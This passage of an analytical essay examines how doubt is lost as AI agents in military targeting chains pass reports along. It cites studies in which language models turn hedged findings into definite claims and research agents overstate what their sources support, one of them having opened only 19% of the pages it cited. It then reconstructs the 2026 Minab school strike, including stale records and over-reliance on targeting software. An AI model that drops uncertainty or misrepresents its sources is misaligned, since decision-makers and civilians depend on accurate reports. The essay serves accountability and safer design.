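The summary is accurate but incomplete. The package field then lists the imagery as a second source, although a picture of a roof and a loading bay can't show what is inside. The word "confirmed" in the request began as an accurate description of the second agent's finding that the building's outline matched the one on file. That finding concerned the building's position, but the request applies the word to its function. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) uses the term "structural flattening" for a related loss, in which an uncertainty value is kept without its link to the thing it qualifies.

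A commander can't work backwards from the request to the evidence behind it. The fourth agent could have written the same sentence if three informants had seen the ammunition in the building last week. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a many-to-one projection. A field that accepts one value looks the same whether the agent was nearly undecided between "depot" and "warehouse" or quite sure. A neatly completed field can also look as if somebody has validated it.

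### How often models drop the doubt

Hospital notes are a fair comparison for source notes because doctors also use set phrases to record how strong their evidence is. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 findings in 1,200 clinical documents, each with the words that showed how certain the writer was, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Three language models then rewrote the documents, either as handover summaries for other clinicians or in plain language for patients.

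Without special instructions, the models kept 33% to 55% of the findings. Of those, only 34% to 46% still had their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% had become definite statements. The models added doubt in only 1% to 2% of cases. Overall, 11% to 24% of all findings reached the new text with their certainty unchanged, calculated for each model and task by multiplying the share of findings kept by the share of those whose certainty was unchanged.

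These percentages are rough. A rule-based program marked the findings, and reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of its markings correct. About a third of the findings were firm denials ("no pneumonia"), not doubts. The three models were also small or already dated. Still, so many of the errors were towards certainty that random marking mistakes are unlikely to explain them.

The models could often recognise doubt when asked about it directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three, assigned 78% of phrases to the right level of certainty. Telling the models to preserve hedged statements raised the share of kept findings with the right certainty to between 43% and 63%.

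A general request for accuracy may not stop a model from overgeneralizing when it summarizes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in one trial turning into a statement about patients in general. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies produced more of these broadened conclusions than simply asking for a summary. In a separate comparison using the same medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. But summaries from three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so the fault isn't built into every model.

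#### Passing a text along

In a targeting chain, each agent rewrites what the last one wrote. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a 195-word news article through 100 steps, instructing each agent to share the important parts with the next. They ran the relay 100 times and tracked 26 details. The place name survived every relay and sums of money usually did, but only 35% of the dates were left at the end, and hedges had a half-life of one step. No targeting chain has 100 steps, but at that rate four are enough to remove most hedges.

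The same researchers also found the opposite effect. They relayed ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and rated their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4, so the tentative versions became firmer and the overconfident ones milder. A drafting agent might therefore soften "confirmed depot" to "depot", but only out of a habit of style, and the commander would learn nothing more about the evidence from the change. Readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals but recalled fewer facts from them.

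#### Newer systems and their cited sources

Newer systems usually cite their sources, so a reader can at least look them up. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined whether the conclusions in such reports are stronger than the cited documents support. For each conclusion, one agent searched those documents for supporting evidence and a second searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5.

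On the largest of their four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's conclusions and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's did too. A model did the scoring, so the differences between systems are probably more reliable than the percentages. The documents that the reports cited already contained the contrary evidence, just as the depot's source note contains "commercial storage not ruled out". One system, GPT-5.6 Luna, had opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

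Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a similar gap between what a model can work out and what it writes. For each of 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, he asked six current systems whether anyone had already studied it. Their answers included 43 claims that an existing paper came close to answering the question, and 34 were wrong. When he had the systems check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. Greater capability doesn't seem to fix this, since among 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgement and their ordinary answer.

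His remedy could be adapted to target packages. It is a fixed template that first gives the model's separate judgement and then, based on the model's checks of the papers, lists what the closest paper leaves unanswered. When all six systems read the same papers, the template raised the share of answers that clearly described an open question as open from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their judgement raised it only to 63%, because the sentences that followed blurred the point again. In a target package, an agent would fill in the function field only after a separate run had compared the proposed wording with the source note.

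Zyskind's larger test shows roughly how informative such a comparison is. The separate checks upheld 230 of 245 correct claims (94%) and 18 of 138 wrong ones (13%), so an upheld claim has a likelihood ratio of about 7. This is good evidence that a source supports the words in the package, but it is no evidence that the source was right about the building.

### Sending a number along with the words

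Attaching a confidence score to each message would help only if the score reflected doubts that arose several agents earlier, and standard methods capture those doubts poorly. *Lost in Communication*, a paper by Emde and colleagues for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests the simplest possible chain, in which one agent answers and a second relays the answer. It applies four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three open-weight models. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. A score computed from the last agent in a chain could therefore reflect high confidence in how to relay "ammunition depot" even though the first agent was close to guessing.

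Even a score from the right agent leaves out the reason for the doubt. A score of "0.6" could mean that the imagery is old and the staff need a new image, or that the only source is unreliable and they need another one. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the first agent's internal state instead. In their small test, mainly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this preserved more information about the uncertainty than a score or a written explanation did. But a commander or an investigator can't read a model's internal state, and agents built on different models may not be able to exchange one.

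Forwarding the whole source note is simpler, but it doesn't fully solve the problem either. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes information that never reaches an agent from information it receives but fails to use, and finds that models can struggle even with complete messages. A package would need a separate field for the age of the evidence, so that the next agent or officer can't easily overlook it.

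### Likelihood and confidence in the sources

American intelligence agencies already require analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for their written analysis, gives analysts a fixed scale of words for likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Confidence describes the basis of the judgement, including how much source material the analysts have and how good it is. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

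An analyst following this rule might write: "The building is likely to be an ammunition depot. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one local source and eight-year-old imagery."

A single percentage can't replace those two sentences, because it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on any one report being genuine. Suppose two buildings each have even odds of being a depot before any reports come in. For the first, one source raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. For the second, three independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, together raise the odds to about the same level (1.6³ ≈ 4). Both packages would show 80%. If one source in each file turns out to have invented its report, the first building falls back to 50%, while the second drops only to 72% (1.6² ≈ 2.6).

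The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate reported information from their own assumptions, and consider alternatives. The source note on the depot does most of this in four short phrases. But the directive applies to analysis by intelligence agencies, and operations staff or their software write the approval request. The standards may therefore stop applying at about the point where the wording changes from "assessed" to "confirmed".

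### Sign-offs that depend on an "if"

By the time a commander opens the request, several specialists may have approved parts of it, each taking it as given that the target is a depot.

| Sign-off | A correct answer if it is a depot | If it is a food wholesaler's |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | An ammunition depot is a military target | The building is civilian |
| Choice of weapon | The weapon will destroy the contents | It will destroy flour and oil |
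| Civilian harm | Few people are likely to be inside | Customers may be queuing outside |
| Draft order | The aircraft can arrive on time | Still correct |

All four people can do their work well without anyone having tested the identification. The Belgrade reviewers chose to strike at midnight to spare an athletic facility near the target, but the target was the wrong building. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, similarly argues that a lawyers' review that started from the outdated classification would not have revealed the basic error.

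The condition can alter the figures in a request as well as their meaning. Suppose that the staff expect 2 civilian deaths if the building is a depot, and that 40 people would die if it is a wholesaler's and the bomb falls during the Friday queue. The previous section put the probability of a depot at about 62%, after allowing for a record twelve years old. The expected number of deaths is then

0.62 × 2 + 0.38 × 40 ≈ 16

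The request would show 2. That figure is correct if its condition holds, but the evidence as a whole supports a figure eight times higher. The expected military benefit is also smaller, because the strike slows the brigade only if the ammunition is there. Someone weighing harm against advantage would therefore underestimate the harm and overestimate the advantage.

Staff could write in each sign-off the condition it depends on, for example "lawful if the building is an ammunition depot; function not checked". An intelligence agency must already abstain when it has nothing to check a claim against, and this would extend that rule to lawyers and planners. A commander who read the same condition in four sign-offs would at least know that the building's function was still unchecked.

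### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it to take every feasible step to check that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security treats this rule as customary law that binds every state. Because the rule covers both groups, the staff remain responsible for this check after they send the package up, and the commander becomes responsible too on receiving it.

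What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Officers who spot a missile launcher about to fire can do much less than officers planning to bomb a warehouse that has stood in the same place for decades. Just Security argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current data. On that reading, eight-year-old imagery of a fixed building would be hard to defend if a satellite could have taken a new picture the same week.

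Article 52 of the treaty adds the same presumption of civilian use in cases of doubt that NATO's doctrine contains. Its examples are places of worship, houses and schools, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a warehouse. The Pentagon used to deny in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained such a presumption, but since a 2023 revision the manual has required commanders to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise. The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. Whatever the threshold, the phrase "commercial storage not ruled out" can have legal effect only if it reaches someone who decides, and in the depot chain the first agent deleted it.

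#### What an approver may take on trust

No commander can visit every building, so an approver has to rely on other people's work to some extent. Lawyers disagree about how far. The strict view, as Just Security describes it, is that the target must actually be a military one. A strike on a civilian building breaks the law on its face, and an honest mistake affects only the attacker's blame. Under the American position, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful satisfies the obligation. Britain took a similar position when it ratified the treaty in 1998, declaring that commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time.

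In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for having been given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. But it also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, and that a few failures don't prove a system inadequate if its precautions work in a very high percentage of cases.

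That seems the most workable position. In an automated chain, a commander can reasonably trust a system that catches wrong identifications, but can know whether it does only if someone has measured how many get through. Even when such trust is reasonable, it is not enough under American doctrine, as Just Security describes it. Targeting officers should not simply accept a classification inherited from a database, and they share responsibility for verification with the lawyers and the commander.

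Under a standard of reasonable belief, the less doubt a request contains, the more reasonable its reader's belief appears afterwards. A commander who approved "confirmed depot" is easier to excuse than one who approved "assessed as depot, imagery eight years old", even though the building and the evidence are the same. The blame would then fall on whoever removed the date, which in the depot chain was a program. Just Security argues that nobody can delegate the legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm, so a person at the point of approval must remain accountable. Holding that person accountable is fair only if they can see what the program left out.

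Criminal liability has a higher threshold. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a conviction for attacking civilian objects generally requires intent and knowledge, and carelessly trusting an outdated record does not meet that standard. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. It covers negligence, but a prosecutor would have to connect the failure to a particular service member who had a duty to check and knew or should have known of that duty. This would be difficult if a source note disappeared between two agents and there was no record of who set them up or reviewed the result.

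### Four questions for the reader of a package

A target package should contain the answers to four questions, whatever the law requires of the approver. The answers are at least partly in the source note, but none are in the approval request.

| Question | Answer for the depot | A reply that doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many separate original sources support the function? | One local source | "Supporting sources: 2" |
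| How old is their information? | The report is twelve years old and the newest image eight | "Record updated last month" |
| Who last looked at the site, and what could they see? | An imagery analyst, who saw the building from above | "Reviewed by four agents" |
| What would show the identification to be false? | Customers at the loading bay, or a food company's name on the gate | "No contrary reporting" |

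The replies in the last column may all be true. "No contrary reporting" is the hardest to judge because it can mean either that analysts searched and found nothing or that nobody searched. A reader can find out which by asking when, where and how analysts searched. If the staff can't say, the accurate entry is "not checked", and it should appear on the same line of the request as the word "depot".

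## Reconstructing a real case: the school in Minab, Iran, 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and American records still classified the site as an IRGC facility. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, from September 2026. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told its reporters that an accumulation of smaller failures led to the strike.

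Because the Pentagon has not published that investigation, much of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. The table shows how firmly each part of the story is established.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Walls and a separate entrance divided the school from the base by about 2016 or 2017 | Documented in satellite images |
| The targeting records kept the old military classification | Reported from unnamed officials |
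| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Commanders set aside warnings that the records were old | Reported from unnamed officials |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Reported from unnamed officials |
| American missiles hit the school | Reported from the Pentagon's inquiry and supported by a UN mission, but Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
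| Reliance on AI contributed to the mistake | Disputed: officials say it did, while the software's maker says nothing shows its product was at fault |
| Intelligence placed a senior Iranian commander at the site | Disputed: a UN mission reports it, but it fits poorly with the other accounts |

The death toll also varies by source. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites the same three figures from the Minab prosecutor, and a count of 157, including 123 children, from independent investigators. Because Drop Site's figures match the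 prosecutor's, both may come from one list.

Other totals are higher. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that the attack had killed at least 175 people, Human Rights Watch reports. Iranian state media gave the number 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* presents this as the total, but Aydogan (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports it as 168 children, plus 14 teachers. The number is more plausibly the total, because the detailed counts put the number of children at around 120. Global News attributes an early figure of more than 160 children, from four days after the strike, to a panel of UN experts citing reports. That figure may also be a total mistaken for the number of children.

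### A record that stopped being true

The military classification was probably correct when an analyst first entered it. Old satellite images show the school site inside the same compound as the IRGC facility. By 2016, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to a July 2026 CNN investigation cited by Common Dreams. The Los Angeles Times dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017. It also describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls beside a soccer pitch, rows for school assembly, and play markings on the ground.

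Anyone could buy these images, but some of the features they show are better evidence than others. A new fence is weak evidence of a change of use, because bases have internal fences too. A football pitch isn't conclusive either, because sailors play football. Play markings are much better evidence. If they were visible at half of all schools and at one in 200 buildings on naval bases (these figures are invented), they would have a likelihood ratio of 1/100 for the military classification. For a record that was 90% reliable, they would reduce the odds that the building was still military from 9:1 to 9:100, or a probability of about 8%.

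An analyst who had to state what the building was used for could therefore have caught the error from a single recent image, but one who only had to confirm its position might have missed it, since the changes were mostly to the walls and the yard. If the site was on a list attached to a standing war plan, the Joint Staff's three-year rule left time for three reviews between the 2016 image and the strike. It isn't public whether anyone carried out those reviews or what the reviewers looked at.

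The neighbouring base may have made the old record more convincing. Middle East Eye reports that missiles hit nearby naval targets at the same time as the school. A reviewer who checked whether the IRGC navy was active in that part of Minab would have found that it was, and the record would have looked sound. But the base would have been there whether or not the building next to it had become a school, so its presence had a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that question.

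### A correction in another system

Some American analysts noticed the changes to the site. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that one of them had detected modifications as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst logged these remarks in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies the targeting process.

This was the earliest known opportunity to correct the record, more than six years before the strike. The analyst's remarks came from a fresh look at the site, so they would have deserved more weight than several confirmations. But they could affect the decision only if they reached someone who used the main database. The 1997 report with the Chinese embassy's correct address in Belgrade had the same problem.

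Nobody has explained publicly why the analyst used the other system. One possible reason is that only certain people may edit the main database's records of installations. This protects the records from careless edits, but someone who notices a change at a site may have to ask somebody else to enter it. The change should also have led to fresh vetting, but the analyst's observation doesn't seem to have reached anyone who could order it.

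CNN's sources gave a similar account. Aydogan writes that, according to one of them, a separate surveillance tool had detected changes to the compound, but the finding never reached the main targeting database or the decision-makers. This could be a second missed correction or another description of the 2019 note. CNN and Bloomberg both relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the case, some of whom may be the same. Until someone publishes the log entry, it is best to count the two reports as one source, possibly two.

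### Warnings that the records were old

CNN's report is the main source for what happened to the records shortly before the war. Much of the intelligence behind the first targets, including the data on the IRGC facility beside the school, was more than ten years old. The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for outdated intelligence. Three people told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list dated from years earlier and "needed to be re-vetted". The officers still allowed the targets onto the strike list. Two of CNN's sources gave the reason as "expediency", meaning that the commanders didn't want to delay the lists much as the war began.

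An alert of this kind shows only that a record is old, not whether the site is a school or a base still in use. If a large part of the list carried the same alert, nothing would have singled out the building in Minab. Fresh vetting would have identified it as a school if someone had looked at a recent image, so on CNN's account this was the clearest late chance to catch the error.

It would also have taken a great deal of work. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If half of them had needed fresh vetting, the Joint Staff, which works in batches of about twenty, would have had about 25 batches to vet. The timetable for urgent requests is 48 hours per batch, so one team working through them in turn would have needed about 50 days. Staff could have handled several batches at once, but the commanders were right that it would have taken time.

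They may also have been accepting a considerable number of errors. If 1% of fixed military sites lose their military use each year, about 10% will have lost it after ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), which is 48 of the 500 old records. At a yearly rate of 0.1%, it is about five. Both rates are invented, but they suggest that approving hundreds of ten-year-old records unchecked would probably put a few wrong buildings on the list even if sites rarely changed use.

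Instead of vetting every target or approving them all, commanders could have struck the targets with current intelligence first and left the others until someone had looked at them. The United States chose the day the war began, and buildings don't move, so strikes on them could wait. The age limits that commands set for their intelligence should have much the same effect. But commanders are allowed to skip vetting, and the public accounts don't make clear whether someone formally used that authority or the targets went ahead without it.

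Analysts did update some of the records before the war, starting with mobile and higher-threat sites and leaving fixed sites for later. This order makes sense for tracking locations, because a missile launcher may move overnight and a building won't. But a building's use can change, and people are unlikely to notice if they have no reason to check it again. One source told CNN that the information was "obviously old."

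### From the record to the first day's target list

Staff entered the Minab site, under its old classification, into Maven, the American targeting software, along with other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day, though the Los Angeles Times does not specify whether the software or a person recommended it. The IRGC navy was high on Central Command's list because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. A building recorded as an IRGC naval facility would have fit that aim well.

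In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well each one served the operation's objectives. People involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Whether the extra hours would have helped catch the mistake depends on how staff would have used them. When staff compare a target with the commander's objectives, they take its function as given. A planner could have spent an afternoon on this and correctly concluded that destroying an IRGC naval facility would help. Someone reading the file slowly might have noticed the date of the record, but no one has shown that they would have.

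The time saved could also have gone into checking old records. Instead, according to the officials, the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets.

Central Command officers produced the coordinates. The New York Times reported in March, as relayed by Human Rights Watch and Middle East Eye, that they used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which collects and analyses intelligence for the military. The coordinates seem to have been accurate. Gulf News reports that UN investigators found the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles hit the building the officers had chosen. As in Belgrade, more precise coordinates would not have helped. But the error at Minab was about what the building was used for, while the Belgrade officer had located the wrong building.

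### How far AI contributed

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some of them expected the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The newspaper could not establish why they expected this.

An officer who held this belief would treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a record was correct. Suppose the officer thinks that the software flags 90% of wrong records and only 10% of correct ones. An unflagged record would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favour of being correct, and an officer who started from even odds would believe that it was 90% likely to be right. If the software does not in fact check whether records are correct, the true ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

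The officials' account must also be reconciled with CNN's report that a platform did warn that records were old, and that senior officers ignored the warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a separate target-development system and the people working in Maven never saw them. In that case, staff could have been reassured by the lack of warnings in Maven after commanders elsewhere in the chain had already dismissed the alerts. If the warnings appeared in Maven itself, the staff were right to expect them, and the failure was in how people responded. These two versions assign fault very differently, and the public reports don't identify the platform clearly enough to show which is correct.

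A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

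Palantir has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its statement doesn't contradict the officials'. Software can meet its contract while its users rely on it for something it doesn't do. A clear notice on the screen, such as "age of intelligence not checked", may do more to fix that than better code. Former senior officers who now work for Palantir keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters, so the company was well placed to hear of a misunderstanding, but nothing public shows that those officers knew of one.

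No public evidence so far shows that a language model identified the school as a military site. This is also unlikely, because the classification dates from before the walls went up and before armed forces had language models to use. One of Maven's newer language-model tools could still have repeated the classification in a summary or used it in a ranking, but officials' published statements refer only to AI in general and do not establish this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October 2026, lists "over-reliance on artificial intelligence" as one of three contributing factors, after flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Minab is therefore good evidence of how an old record can pass through a highly automated chain, but not of how often language-model agents make or adopt false identifications.

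#### The function that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir built a new function into Maven, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The function rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for "factors that would disqualify a target", and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies.

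The function's value depends on which data it can read. If it has only the main database, it will find a record for an IRGC facility and other entries that agree because they are based on that record. It could have caught the Minab error if it also had access to the system with the 2019 remarks, or if it compared the site's recorded use with a recent image. The report of "some anomalies" isn't enough to judge the function without knowing how many wrong records it examined and missed, or how many correct ones it flagged. If CNN's sources are right that commanders set aside the earlier alerts, a new kind of alert will help only if commanders have to act on it.

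### The review that did not happen

Civilian-harm specialists work out who lives and works around a target, whether civilians are likely to be present, and whether another way of striking would endanger fewer of them. The Biden administration expanded this work after the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

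Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years.

The cuts could have mattered because spending just five minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours. Ten people could do that in little more than one working day, while one person would need more than ten working days. But if commanders had decided not to consult the team, even a team of ten would not have seen the site.

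The officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. It might have, since it was the most likely of the checks described so far to use information from outside the target file. Mapping the civilian surroundings means finding nearby schools, clinics and homes. The officials said the school operated openly, so a specialist could have found it without doubting the military record. But a hurried specialist might have drawn a circle around the building, assumed everything inside the old compound was military, and counted only the civilians outside it.

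### The UN mission's findings

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its findings on 17 September 2026. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, summarises them. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike on the school and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. It described the school as a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, although Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into that city on the day of the attack.

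Besides finding a breach of the duty to verify targets, the mission concluded that the failure "went beyond negligence", because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Recklessness is a much more serious charge than trusting an old record in good faith, and it depends on what the commanders knew.

If they received the warnings that CNN's sources described, those warnings are the most direct evidence so far that they knew of a risk. But a warning attached to a large part of a target list is stronger evidence that they knew some records might be wrong than that anyone thought this particular building might be civilian. A prosecutor would probably want to know whether a warning named the Minab site, who saw it, and who decided to go ahead. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Shalev reports that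 the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply, so it probably had little access to the American files.

According to Reuters, the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian military commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. If so, someone had a recent report about the site, so a stale record can't be the whole explanation.

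Both accounts could be true. A source might have reported that a commander was "at the IRGC compound in Minab", and staff might have used the old record to decide which buildings belonged to that compound. The new report would then have made the target appear more current without correcting the old error. This is only conjecture, and the mission or the officials may instead be wrong about the role of that intelligence. The date and exact wording of the report about the commander would help settle the question, but neither is public.

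### The American position and the unpublished report

President Trump first suggested, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. In June he said that "mistakes are made" and "war is nasty", and that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. On 14 July he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Gulf News reported that the White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's findings. Officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians.

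That statement doesn't answer the accusation that American forces failed to check what they were attacking. Planners could have sincerely believed that the building was a naval facility, had no wish to harm civilians, and still have broken their duty to verify the target. Hegseth was more direct on 10 November. Mother Jones' *Hegseth lashes out at impeachment push, accuses critics of "sabotage"* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every one was a lawful operation" in response to articles of impeachment that cite the school strike. The National's *Pentagon chief Hegseth says impeachment effort is a 'farce'* (2026) adds that the articles accuse him of a "systematic deterioration" in the checks meant to protect civilians. The impeachment articles put the number of civilians killed or injured in Minab at more than 200.

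Some Pentagon staff apparently knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and a preliminary review in early March reached the same conclusion. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. That is the closest to an on-the-record acknowledgement, though Shalev's newsletter is a weaker source than a transcript.

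The full investigation began in March. Its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 19 June, KABC described the investigation as being in its final stages (*Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026), and ABC News covered an attempt to make the Pentagon hand over the result (*Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

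By mid-October, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months, and Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. But the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was still going on. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report to the committee within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon treated the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft would also require the release of the report, and in mid-October negotiators were still working on a common text.

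The elections have since passed. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, said the Pentagon had still not disclosed the reasons for the strike. News searches from November onwards found no sign that the report had been published.

The delay affects more than the question of blame. Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council argues in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* that it risks repeating such errors, and he points to later American strikes on a family home and a wedding party. It isn't clear that those strikes had the same cause. But other commands may hold records as old as the one for Minab, and the people who maintain them would need to know which system held the 2019 note and why the warnings did not stop the strike.

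## Choosing where to check

Several people could have questioned the record for the school at Minab, but they had different evidence and different amounts of time. No armed force can examine every candidate closely at every step, so it has to decide where a check will catch the most misidentifications for the effort. The table compares five places to check, in the order a candidate reaches them.

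| Place | Evidence available | Independence | Cost and delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Date and source of each statement | Partial: a date doesn't depend on the label, but says little about one building | Seconds, by software | Recent mistakes |
| Matching records | The rival matches and their scores | Partial: all from the same records | Little at first, more as rivals multiply | A true answer that is not among the rivals; a record that has become false |
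| Before drafting | Other original images, intercepts and reports, or new ones | High, if the checker does not see the label | Perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, or days if someone has to collect new evidence | Facts that none of the sources can show |
| Approval | The package, and whatever the commander asks for | Low, unless the commander goes outside the package | Minutes, but of a senior officer's time | Whatever the package leaves out |
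| Just before the strike | Live video or a very recent image | High for people and vehicles in view | An aircraft and crew, and possibly a lost opportunity | Who uses the inside of a building |

Fresh evidence about a target tends to arrive late in the chain, when there is least time to act on it.

### Reading the record

Software can check the dates of a thousand records in seconds. It should check when somebody last observed what the site was used for, and treat a record without that date as old. Otherwise the most poorly sourced records would get the least attention.

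An old date doesn't show that a building has changed use, so this check is mainly useful for deciding which candidates need a closer look. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 candidates are wrongly identified, and that 40 of those errors are among the 300 candidates whose records are more than ten years old. About 13% of the identifications with old records are then wrong, compared with 1.4% of those with newer records. Staff with time to examine 300 candidates could find up to 40 errors by choosing those with old records, compared with about 15 by choosing at random.

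The reports of ignored warnings at Minab suggest that the check should do more than issue an alert. A rule that keeps an old record off the strike list until someone enters a new observation would be harder to ignore, though commanders would still need a way to override it in an emergency.

### Keeping rival matches open

Matching software often passes on only the best match, even when the next one is nearly as likely. Suppose it gives man A a 60% chance of being the wanted commander and man B 30%. An informant later says the commander walks with a limp, which fits B's file four times as well as A's. If the commander's file still lists both men, the odds change from 2 to 1 in favor of A to 2 to 1 in favor of B. If it lists only A, an analyst will probably treat the limp as a detail missing from A's file.

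The same method works for tracks. After two similar lorries pass under a bridge, the software can label both "possibly the missile carrier" until someone reads a number plate. But ten unresolved two-way choices give 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions of events, so the software has to drop the least likely ones and may drop the true one. A simple compromise is to forbid anyone to draft an order while the probability of a competing match is above a set limit, such as 5%.

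This check would not catch the error in the invented depot's record, because the matching step does not account for the possibility that the same building has a different use.

### Identifying the target again without the label

An analyst who has seen a site labeled a depot is likely to look for a depot. So in a blind re-identification, an analyst receives the site's coordinates and the original evidence, but not the label or the reports it came from. The analyst writes down what the site probably is and what else it could be, and only then compares the answer with the file.

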